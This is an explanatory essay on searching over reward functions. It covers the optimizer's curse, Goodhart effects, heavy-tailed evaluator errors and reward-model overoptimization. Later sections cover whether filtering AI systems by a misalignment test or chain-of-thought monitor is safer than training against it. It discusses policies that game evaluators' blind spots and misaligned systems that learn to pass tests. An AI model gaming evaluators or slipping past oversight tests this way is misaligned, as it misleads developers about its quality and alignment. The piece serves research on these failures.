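# Optimization pressure on the choice of objective: does searching harder for a reward function select for evaluator errors?

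## Two searches: one for a policy, one for its objective

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot or a conversation with a user. At each step it receives a description of the current situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward). A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it more often takes actions that tend to bring more total reward. The result is a policy, which determines what the agent does in each situation. A robot arm's policy, for instance, turns the positions of the joints and nearby objects into motor commands.

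The rewards come from a reward function, or objective, the rule that scores behaviour during training. A designer who wants a robot arm to pick up a cup might write a few lines of code that add up the gripper's closeness to the cup, a bonus for touching it, and the cup's height above the table. The training algorithm works the same way whatever these numbers mean. Policy training is a search through possible policies for one that scores well on one fixed objective.

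Designers also search among objectives. They write a reward function, train a policy on it, look at the result, change the function and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. In newer systems, a language model writes the candidates and a program runs the loop. Either way, an evaluator has to score the trained policies so that the search can keep the best objective. The evaluator may be a person watching video, a benchmark, a user metric such as time spent in an app, or an AI model acting as judge. Its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want (the intended goal), and it reflects that goal only in part.

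The search for a policy optimizes a given reward function, while the search for a reward function selects for a high score from the evaluator. *R^2E* (2026), a system for automated reward design, makes this separation explicit. It uses the task metric to select among reward functions, and policy training never has access to that metric.

### The reward design problem

The formal statement of objective search goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. Recent work such as that of Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, who had a language model write reward functions for simulated robots, uses essentially this form:

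$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(A(R))\right]$$

$R$ is one candidate reward function, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all candidates open to the search, such as a few thousand combinations of numbers in one study and every program a language model might write in another. $A$ is the training procedure, including its algorithm, settings and environment. It takes in $R$ and returns a policy, $A(R)$. $F$ is the evaluator's score for that policy, a single number. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, which is the average over all sources of randomness, such as the agent's random early actions. "Arg max" selects the candidate with the highest average score, $R^*$.

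Ma and colleagues add a condition that matters in practice. The search can access $F$ only by submitting a trained policy and getting a number back, so each query requires a full training run. A practical search over programs tries only some members of $\mathcal{R}$, trains a policy on each one once or a few times instead of computing a true average, and keeps the top scorer, written here as $\hat{R}$ to distinguish it from the ideal $R^*$.

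The formula takes $F$ as given. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, note that a person can supply $F$ or a system can derive it automatically; in their own system, language models create the metrics from a written description of the task. The formula has no term for what the designers want, so let $G$ be the value of a policy by the intended goal, on the same scale as $F$. If $F$ and $G$ agreed on every policy, a stronger objective search could still waste computing time or select a reward function that scored well by chance, but it could not find a policy that raises $F$ while lowering $G$.

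### Why the designer's own measure can be a poor reward

One reason to search for $R$, rather than train the agent directly on the designer's measure of success, is that such measures are often sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An untrained robot arm that moves at random almost never earns the 1, so it has almost no signal to learn from. Booth and colleagues give this as the usual reason practitioners substitute a denser reward function, which also rewards partial progress.

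Singh and colleagues showed the effect in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world on a six-by-six grid with internal walls. Food sits in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's lifetime. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating makes it not hungry for one time step, but fails if the agent is thirsty. Drinking makes it not thirsty until thirst returns, which happens with probability 0.1 at every step. The evaluator, which Singh and colleagues call the fitness function, gives one point for each step on which the agent is not hungry and none for drinking.

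The two corners can be 5 to 16 steps apart. On the longest route, an agent that drinks once and then walks straight to the food has less than a one-in-five chance of still being able to eat when it arrives, even if every move succeeds. Useful meals are therefore rare early in training, and the link between water and food is hard to learn from meals alone.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a fixed number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They trained agents on every one, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The winner had these values:

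| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Being fed gives by far the highest reward. But the agent is hungry nearly all the time, and its reward is then 0.04 higher if it is not thirsty. Drinking therefore raises its reward immediately, whether or not it goes on to eat. In the bottom row, the reward is higher when the agent is thirsty, but this has little effect because those states are so rare. The best reward function that distinguished only "fed" from "not fed" did worse, and all those that beat it penalized thirst during hunger. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. Results were best at 0.04, and when the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent kept its thirst quenched but ate too little.

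In a second experiment, boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions gave reward for opening boxes, so the agent practised on empty ones and could feed itself as soon as food appeared. Singh, Lewis and colleagues later concluded in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that there is no sharp line between rewards for the goal itself and rewards for things that help achieve it, only differences in how directly they are connected to the goal.

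The benefit depends on the learner's limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied those limits in a grid where a simulated bird looks for worms and the designer counts worms eaten. An agent that could plan eight or more steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, did best with the worm count as its reward. An agent that could not plan at all acted randomly under any reward. For agents in between, an added reward for actions not taken recently helped greatly, because it made them explore systematically. In another version, the agent could not see the worm from a distance. Per 100,000 steps, it ate fewer than one worm with the worm count as its reward, about 600 when moving at random, and about 7,450 with the reward found by search, which put most of its weight on trying neglected actions.

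A good reward function for a limited learner may well look nothing like the designer's measure, so a mismatch between the two is not a sign that the search has gone wrong. Judging the search therefore requires evidence from the policy's behaviour as well as the code of $\hat{R}$. In Hungry Thirsty, the goal is the number of fed steps, so $F$ and $G$ coincide by construction. The experiment shows why someone would search for an objective, but it could not have revealed a flaw in the evaluator because there was none.

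### One round of objective search

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, presents BIRD, a common framework for comparing methods of automated reward design. The paper includes one round of the loop from an actual run of Eureka, the method that Ma and colleagues introduced. The task is to press a button, and it comes from Meta-World, a set of simulated chores for a robot arm.

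Eureka gives the language model a description of the task and the simulation's code, without its built-in reward function. The model writes eight candidate reward functions, and all eight pass a quick check that they run and return usable numbers. Eureka then trains one policy on each candidate for a million steps and measures how often each policy succeeds. Success rates range from 0% for candidate H to 89% for candidate A, so Eureka keeps A and discards the other seven.

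A is a sum of components, including "reach", "press" and "center", and the language model next gets a report showing how each one changed during training. The model uses the report to write a revised version, A′, and another round can begin. In the framework's main comparisons, a full search by this method ran for five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 trained policies. Ma and colleagues' original experiments used 16 candidates a round for five rounds and repeated the whole search five times per task.

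Candidate A's 89% comes from a benchmark that counts a 500-step attempt as a success if Meta-World's success flag comes on during at least one step. A policy that pressed the button and then kept hitting the panel until time ran out would therefore score as well as one that pressed the button and stopped. Nothing in the paper suggests that A's policy did this, although the paper's human raters did find high-scoring policies with unnatural movements on some other tasks.

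### Blind spots, selection pressure and Goodhart's law

A blind spot is a kind of behaviour that the evaluator scores higher than the intended goal warrants ($F > G$). Hammering at the panel would be a blind spot of the button test if the designer cared about the panel. An evaluator that ignores the robot's colour has no blind spot there, since colour does not affect the goal. Evaluators can also score good behaviour too low. The search then discards some good candidates, but it ranks candidates with inflated scores near the top.

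Selection pressure is how strongly a search favours high scores. It grows with the number of candidates and with how much earlier scores influence new candidates. Drawing eight reward functions independently and keeping the best applies mild pressure, while generating forty over five rounds, with each round built on the last winner, applies more. The second search is adaptive, meaning that it uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. If an adaptive search finds a flaw that raises scores, it can refine that flaw in later rounds, which independent random sampling cannot do.

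Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it is optimized. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) describes how selection alone can produce this effect. Picking the top scorer favours the rare candidates whose scores overstate their quality, and the more candidates a search ranks, the more likely one of these is to come out on top. Akhbari is writing about AI agents that carry out research, so the argument applies to reward functions by analogy. Akhbari also doesn't say how quickly the likelihood grows. In some settings, the score and the goal may rise together over the whole range that any real search covers.

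Searching harder for a reward function can also remove flaws that the evaluator detects. Reward functions often have flaws that policies exploit. Behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose is usually called specification gaming. In Booth and colleagues' study of Hungry Thirsty, for example, one expert wrote a reward function under which the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. An evaluator that counts fed steps gives such a policy a score near zero, so an objective search would reject the reward function. The worry is what more search does with flaws that the evaluator misses.

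The question is whether, with the evaluator, the training procedure and the set of possible objectives held fixed, more selection pressure makes the selected objective, $\hat{R}$, more likely to train a policy that owes its score to a blind spot in the evaluator. If it does, the score $F$ might rise faster than the true value $G$ while $G$ keeps improving. The stronger search would then still produce a better system, but the score would overstate how good it is. The much more serious possibility is that $G$ might start to fall, in which case the designers would have done better to search less.

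### Three ways a winning objective can disappoint

When the winner of a search performs worse in use than its score indicated, a blind spot is one of three possible causes. Much of the published evidence concerns the other two.

A reward function can overfit to the training setup, so that it suits one learner and not another. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if another does worse in the setups used for the search but better across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. The evaluator may have scored every policy correctly, and the mistake is to expect the same result after $A$ has changed. Sorg and colleagues' experiments with worm-hunting agents show why this should be common, since the best reward varied with how far ahead the agent could plan. The BIRD researchers deliberately chose a modest learner for Meta-World, because a stronger one solves several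 of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward function, which hides the differences between reward functions.

Training involves chance, so the same reward function can produce a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next. Cardenoso and Caarls found the variation in automated reward design so large that the average candidate failed and only repeated runs turned up good ones. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep one that was high partly by luck, so the winning score is, on average, an overestimate. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it can happen even when there is no flaw in what the evaluator measures. Researchers check for it by training again with fresh seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. When Metoyer (2026) did this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, the top three rewards from an adaptive search all scored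 lower, but the top three from a random search scored higher, so luck may not fully explain the drop.

A policy **exploits a blind spot** when it gets a high score under $F$ through behaviour that would lower its score under $G$. The high score is not a lucky run, since the expected value of $F$ matches the value found in the search.

Candidate A from the button-press round illustrates how to tell these apart. If A were trained again with new seeds and its success rate dropped from 89% to 60%, the first figure was partly luck. If the rate held up under new seeds but fell sharply with a different training algorithm, A was overfit to its setup. If the rate stayed at 89% under every seed and algorithm while the arm wrecked the panel, the cause would be a blind spot in the evaluator, and retraining scored by the same success flag would not reveal it. Finding it takes a held-out evaluator, which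 is a test used only to check the search's result. That test must also measure something the original evaluator missed, such as the force on the panel, because a second benchmark that reads the same success flag would have the same blind spot.

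## What picking the best-scoring objective does, mathematically

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved for decisions in general that the highest of several noisy scores is, on average, an overestimate. Take $n$ options, where option $i$ has true value $G_i$ and score $F_i$. The scores are unbiased, so over many repetitions the average of $F_i$ is $G_i$. Let $w$ be the option with the highest score and $b$ the option with the highest true value. Then

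$$F_w - G_w \;\ge\; F_w - G_b \;\ge\; F_b - G_b$$

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds $G_b$, and the right one because no score exceeds $F_w$. The last term averages to zero because $b$ does not depend on the scores and its score is unbiased. The average overestimate, $F_w - G_w$, is therefore at least zero, and is positive whenever noise sometimes determines which objective wins. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this short form of the proof, which does not assume that the errors are independent or follow a bell curve.

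The overestimate can be large. If three options are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the top score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. Real differences between the options shrink the overestimate, because the best option then needs less error in its favor to score highest. Smith and Winkler first overstated this effect. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, they raised the overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 in a published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

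Only errors that differ between candidates have this effect. If an evaluator adds five points to every policy's score, the scores are inflated, but the ranking and the winner stay the same.

### Normal errors: the score inflates and the policy still improves

The evaluator's error is $\xi = F - G$. Suppose that, across candidate reward functions, the true value of the trained policy follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the error independently follows the same distribution. The error is a lasting misjudgement of the policy, so retraining with fresh seeds would reproduce it. The search draws $n$ candidates and keeps the one that scores highest.

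Scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 respectively, so the winner's mean score is $\sqrt{2}$ times these values.

| Candidates | Winner's mean score | Winner's mean true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

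The true value is half the score because value and error vary equally, so each accounts on average for half of any high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal variables with mean zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid F = f] = f \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$$

If the evaluator were much worse, with errors twice as spread out as the true values, only a fifth of the score would reflect real value. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates would still have a true value of 1.45 on average, well above that of a random pick.

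Under these assumptions, searching harder always misleads the designers more, but it also always gives them a better policy. The improvement is slow, since a hundred times as many training runs raise the true value only from 1.09 to 2.29. More objective search can make the policy worse only if at least one of these assumptions fails.

### One bad candidate in a thousand

The next version of the example adds a blind spot to the evaluator, so each candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of training a policy that scores 10 but is truly worth −5. The other candidates behave as before. A score of 10 is about seven standard deviations above their mean, so the bad policy is selected whenever it appears.

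| Candidates | Chance of meeting the blind spot | Winner's mean score | Winner's mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.01 | −2.3 |

The true value peaks at roughly 1.27, with about 40 candidates. By about 350 candidates it is back to zero, no better than choosing a reward function at random. The mean score rises throughout, so it gives no sign that the true value has started to fall.

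The decline occurs because the chance of meeting a rare flaw grows faster with the number of candidates, $n$, than the value gained from ordinary candidates. That value grows roughly with the square root of $\log n$. If each candidate has probability $p$ of having the flaw, the chance of meeting it is $1 - (1-p)^n$, which grows almost in proportion to $n$ while it is small. A flaw too rare to matter in a search of ten candidates can therefore dominate a search of a thousand.

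To be selected, the bad policy must also outscore the good candidates. Suppose a smaller flaw gives it a score of 3 instead of 10. Searching 1,000 candidates is then safer than searching 10 or 100. The bad policy wins about 0.9% of searches with 10 candidates and 1.8% with 100, but practically none with 1,000, because some ordinary policy almost always scores above 3.

In the example, a score of 10 would look odd next to ordinary winners at around 4.6. A success rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how far an exploit can outscore legitimate policies, but a policy that reaches 100% by exploiting the test looks the same as one that has mastered the task.

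### Heavy tails, and errors that depend on value

The blind spot was a separate group of bad candidates, added by hand. A smooth distribution of errors can have a similar effect if its tail is heavy, meaning that the chance of a very large error decays more slowly than any exponential as the error size grows.

A policy could score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If both quantities follow the standard normal distribution, the even split is about 70 billion times likelier. Suppose instead that the true value is still normal but the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $1/x^3$. An error above 10 is then only eight times rarer than an error above 5, while a true value near 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than one near 0. In this case, nearly every policy that scores 10 is mediocre, and most of its score is evaluator error.

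In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are independent of true value, the effect of selecting harder depends on the error's tail. They keep only policies that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the mean true value of the remaining policies falls back to the average of all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, their mean true value rises without limit.

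So with independent errors, heavy tails at worst make the search useless in the limit, leaving the designers with the equivalent of a random pick. Searching harder may still lose the gains from a milder search. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) plots a case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. As selection gets stricter, expected true value first climbs and then drops sharply to the unselected average.

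Selection can lead to a below-average true value, as with the −5 policy, only if errors depend on value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, and stricter selection drives the true value to its minimum. When value and error are jointly normal, they find that selection raises the true value even if the two are correlated, provided value varies more than error. If instead errors are twice as spread out as values and have a correlation of −0.75 with them, the expected true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

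Light tails therefore don't guarantee that the top-scoring policies are good. Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the evaluator scores very good and very bad policies exactly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for policies within one point of average. A very good policy can score 6 only if its true value is 6, which almost never happens. A slightly above-average policy needs only an error of about 5, so nearly all the top scorers are mediocre.

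Dependence of this kind arises easily when the evaluator has a wrong picture of the world. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm that repeatedly suggests content and adjusts to a user's requests for more or less of some quality. The user's tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has shown, and the evaluator underestimates this drift. The candidate algorithms differ only in the size of their adjustments. Although the evaluator's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across 100,000 candidates, the candidate it ranked highest, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the true goal.

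Kwa and colleagues examined two real evaluators, both open reward models, which are neural networks that score text by predicting human preferences. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense found only small gains. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the spread of scores, not of errors. It also comes from text, where sampling thousands of candidates takes little compute. In an objective search every sample is a full training run, so seeing even one score from the top ten-thousandth would typically take thousands of runs.

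### Objective search as a restricted search over policies

The candidates so far have been bare numbers, but in an objective search each one is a reward function that training turns into a policy. Ignoring the randomness of training, let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies the system could follow, and let

$$\Pi_{\mathcal{R}} = \{A(R) : R \in \mathcal{R}\}$$

be the policies that training reaches from some candidate. Choosing $R$ to maximize $F(A(R))$ amounts to choosing the policy in $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$ with the highest $F$. Objective search is policy search over a smaller set.

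This restriction removes many exploits. For example, an AI judge might give high marks to any robot arm that traces a certain odd pattern in front of the camera. Training directly on the judge's marks could find the pattern gradually, if each slightly better tracing earned a slightly higher mark. A search over objectives finds it only if some candidate reward function happens to train an arm to trace it, which is unlikely for a reward built from gripper distances and button contact. The evaluator affects the policy only through the choice of candidate, and picking one of 80 reward functions conveys at most $\log_2 80$, or about 6.3 bits, of information about the evaluator's quirks. An adaptive search conveys more, especially if a language model reads detailed reports between rounds. This limited flow of information from evaluator to policy is one reason to think that selecting by a test is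 safer than training on it.

The restriction doesn't rule out exploits that are by-products of a sensible-looking objective. For example, a reward for firm contact with a button may well train a robot arm to hammer the panel, even though nobody wrote a reward for hammering.

The restriction can also fail to protect because a well-shaped reward makes the agent competent, and some flaws in an evaluator take competence to exploit. Direct training on a sparse evaluator can teach the agent almost nothing, including how to exploit those flaws. This happened to Sorg and colleagues' short-sighted worm-hunter, which learned almost nothing when its reward was the worm count.

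Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, provides tools for making such comparisons exact. The paper compares three ways of using a score to change a language model's behaviour: updating its weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting a lasting prompt. Its framework builds on a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, which attributes the exploitation of scores to three causes: a complex goal is compressed into a simple score, that score is strongly optimized, and the model and evaluator adapt to each other.

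Wahi defines a policy's gap as its proxy score minus its true value, $F - G$ in the notation used here. He proves that adding policies to a set cannot shrink its worst-case gap, because the original policies are all still in it. Since $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$ lies inside $\Pi$, the worst-case gap in an objective search is no larger than in an unrestricted search. Similarly, expanding a grid of a few thousand reward functions to include every program that a language model might write can enlarge the worst-case gap but not shrink it.

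This result concerns what the sets contain. Wahi points out that a search of the larger set may miss an exploit that a better-organized search of the smaller set finds quickly. The result also doesn't imply that objective search is safer than a single run of training on $F$. That run yields one policy, $A(F)$, and if $F$ is among the candidates, $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$ contains that policy and many others.

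#### How far selection moves the outcome

Another of Wahi's tools measures distance. Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ outputs from a fixed source and returns the one with the highest score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, in units called nats, how much the distribution of returned outputs differs from the source. For best-of-$n$ it satisfies

$$d \;\le\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

a bound related to the results in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). It allows at most 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. The same formula covers an objective search with independent draws, if the source is the whole procedure of drawing one reward function and training a policy on it.

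Wahi shows that if the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, selection changes the average gap by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. This limit is useful for two candidates, where it equals $0.31M$. But the change can never exceed $M$ anyway, and the formula already gives more than $M$ at 20 candidates. A Eureka search in Ma and colleagues' original experiments trained 80 policies, and it was adaptive, so each round drew on a new source. The bound gives no useful limit for a search of that kind.

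A method that can move further from its starting point is not necessarily more exposed to an evaluator's flaw. Wahi's counterexample has three outputs, all truly worth 0, and an evaluator that wrongly gives the middle one a score of 1. The source picks each with probability 1/3, so the gap between its expected score and its true value is 1/3. One method can shift the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280. Another can shift them only to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, a divergence of 0.013. The second method can reach a larger gap, 0.4, because it shifts probability towards the overrated output. The first shifts probability away from that output, so its worst gap is the 1/3 it began with.

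Wahi's larger example, with five outputs, shows that the effect of best-of-$n$ depends heavily on which outputs the evaluator overrates. When it overrates two poor outputs that are rare in the source, best-of-$n$ raises the true value from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at $n = 8$, but the value falls below 0.31 before $n$ reaches 100. When it overrates a worthless output that makes up half of the source, heavier selection favours that output with no initial improvement in true value. The number of candidates in an objective search is therefore of little use for predicting the result unless we also know how often ordinary reward functions train the overrated behaviour.

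### What training adds

That frequency depends on training. Random policies rarely do anything extreme, so selecting among them would seldom find an elaborate exploit. But training pushes each policy towards the extreme of its candidate objective before the evaluator scores it.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a slightly wrong reward can improve behaviour at first and damage it later. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, we can describe a policy by listing how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the entries in this list. The possible lists form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it.

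If the proxy reward and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid raises both. Eventually training reaches a face and has to turn, following the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face forces another turn, which takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises less steeply and the risk of lowering the true reward increases.

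Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, cliff walks, random environments and tree-shaped environments. They built proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, which gave 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. The effect was therefore common, but most experiments did not show it. They also derived a rule for stopping training early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented every drop but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

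In an objective search, each candidate $R$ serves as the proxy, and the evaluator scores the policy only at the end of the path. A candidate whose path ends in damage keeps its high score if the evaluator cannot detect that damage.

In the worked case with the −5 policy, we can express this through $p$, the share of reward functions that train the bad behaviour, which stronger training can raise. A search of ten candidates has a 1% chance of meeting the flaw if $p$ is one in a thousand, and an 18% chance if $p$ is one in fifty. While the risk is small, it is about $n \times p$, so doubling the share of candidates that go wrong has the same effect as doubling the length of the search. The number of candidates therefore measures only the pressure from searching over reward functions and leaves out the pressure from training on each one.

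Stronger training can also turn a harmless objective into a harmful one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. The theorem concerns a single objective rather than a search, but it is relevant to the common practice of searching with a weaker learner to save compute and then training a stronger one on the best-scoring objective. In that case, the evaluator has scored only what the weaker learner could do with the objective.

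Training also makes the effects of evaluator errors persist. If best-of-$n$ selection picks an overrated essay, the result is one bad essay, but an overrated policy keeps acting in situations the evaluator never tested. A robot arm that learned to press hard because it was rewarded for force will probably press hard on a glass panel too. Wahi similarly notes that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. Policies do not always keep the same objective outside training, and some learn habits that only happened to work during training. If designers reuse the reward function in another environment, training there will also optimize for its flaws.

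### Measurements from policies optimized against a fixed proxy

The best-known measurements of this kind of decline come from language models and do not involve any search over objectives. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized GPT-3 models against these proxies. With $d$ now the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the true score followed

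$$G_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and the formula, which Gao and colleagues had fitted on up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

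The best-of-$n$ curve is the more relevant of the two for objective search because that method never trains the language model on the proxy. Selection alone made the true score fall. But the candidates were pieces of text, available by the tens of thousands, and the evaluator was a learned model that grows less reliable on unfamiliar text. A robot benchmark that applies a fixed rule to 80 trained policies has far fewer candidates and doesn't use a learned evaluator.

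Gao and colleagues noted that independent normal noise could not explain their curves, because under their formula the true score would have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, and suggest that the error is not independent of the true score, since text that exploits a reward model may have features that people dislike. If so, the true score fell for the same reason as in the case of the −5 policy. Kwa and colleagues leave open the possibility that the reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails instead.

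Searching over 80 independent candidates gives a divergence of at most 3.4 nats, but the experiments suggest that this figure should not be used to place an objective search on these curves. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues concluded that divergence should not be used to compare different methods. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

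Later work has asked how much optimization a given evaluator can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They prove, for an idealized model, that the achievable gain in true score grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

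up to constants, where $M$ is now the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the allowed divergence. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimization has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In the experiments, the peak true score tracked $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with the fit explaining 95% to 99% of the variation.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing against a reward model resembles picking the best of many independent normal variables using noisy comparisons. This is close to the first worked case, but adds a limit on what the evaluator has learned. That limit rises slowly with the number of comparisons. In the idealized formula, doubling the achievable gain requires raising that number to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

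## Whether selecting by a test is safer than training on it

A developer with a test for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue something other than what their developers intend, can use it in two ways. One is to make the test part of the training objective, so that every training step pushes the system towards passing. The other is to keep the test out of training, run it at the end and discard any system that fails. Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that the second use is much safer, although both select for passing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a long post on which tests to train on and which to hold back, takes up his argument. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers.)

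Objective search uses its evaluator to select among reward functions. If MacDermott is right, this should be less prone to exploit the evaluator than training directly on its score.

### The argument

MacDermott imagines a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned system, and a test that passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. In this example, a slight change to the weights of any misaligned system that fails the test would make it pass but leave it misaligned.

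In the filtering strategy, the developer draws an idea at random, trains a system, tests it and starts again with another random idea if it fails. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the first system to pass is aligned:

$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

Of 1,000 ideas, 100 would yield aligned systems, and 90 of those systems would pass the test. The other 900 would yield misaligned systems, and 90 of those would also pass. Filtering therefore raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%, and getting a system that passes takes an average of 5.6 training runs.

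A system that passes on the twentieth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first. Unlike the search that found the policy worth −5, which kept the highest score, the filter stops at the first pass, so earlier failures don't raise the standard for passing.

The developer could instead penalize failure during training. A misaligned system needs only a slight change to pass, so training will probably make that change and leave the misalignment in place. Every system then passes, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%. MacDermott is less sure of this figure than of the 50%, which follows from the assumptions, because the 10% depends on a judgement about what training would do.

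In his analogy, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and each uses a short translation as the test. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate. The first person who can do it very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, so people who don't speak French can look up the answer before they reach him. Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else who walked past the poster.

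### When the search learns from the test

Alice's method depends on meeting people who did not prepare for her question, and the 50% figure likewise holds only if each new idea is drawn without regard to earlier test results. MacDermott concedes that developers rarely work this way. They usually adapt their search to earlier results and aim for the highest score, which exposes them to the optimizer's curse. He still considers ordinary validation closer to random sampling than to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training.

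Suppose, extending his example, that 1% of ideas produce misaligned systems that always pass the test. Filtering randomly drawn ideas still works almost as well. But if an adaptive search raises the share of these ideas to 30%, and they displace only ideas whose failures the test usually detects, most of the benefit of filtering disappears.

| | Aligned | Misaligned, always passes | Misaligned, passes 10% of the time | Chance that a passing system is aligned |
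|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott's example | 10% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| A few undetectable failures | 10% | 1% | 89% | 48% |
| After adaptive search | 10% | 30% | 60% | 20% |

The last row is pessimistic in holding the aligned share at 10%, since a search that learns from the test should also find more ideas that work. Suppose instead that variations on an idea behave like the original, and that each round of the search draws every kind of idea in proportion to how often it passed in the rounds before. Starting from the second row, the chance that a passing system is aligned then changes as follows:

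| Rounds of testing | Chance that a passing system is aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 22 | 50% |
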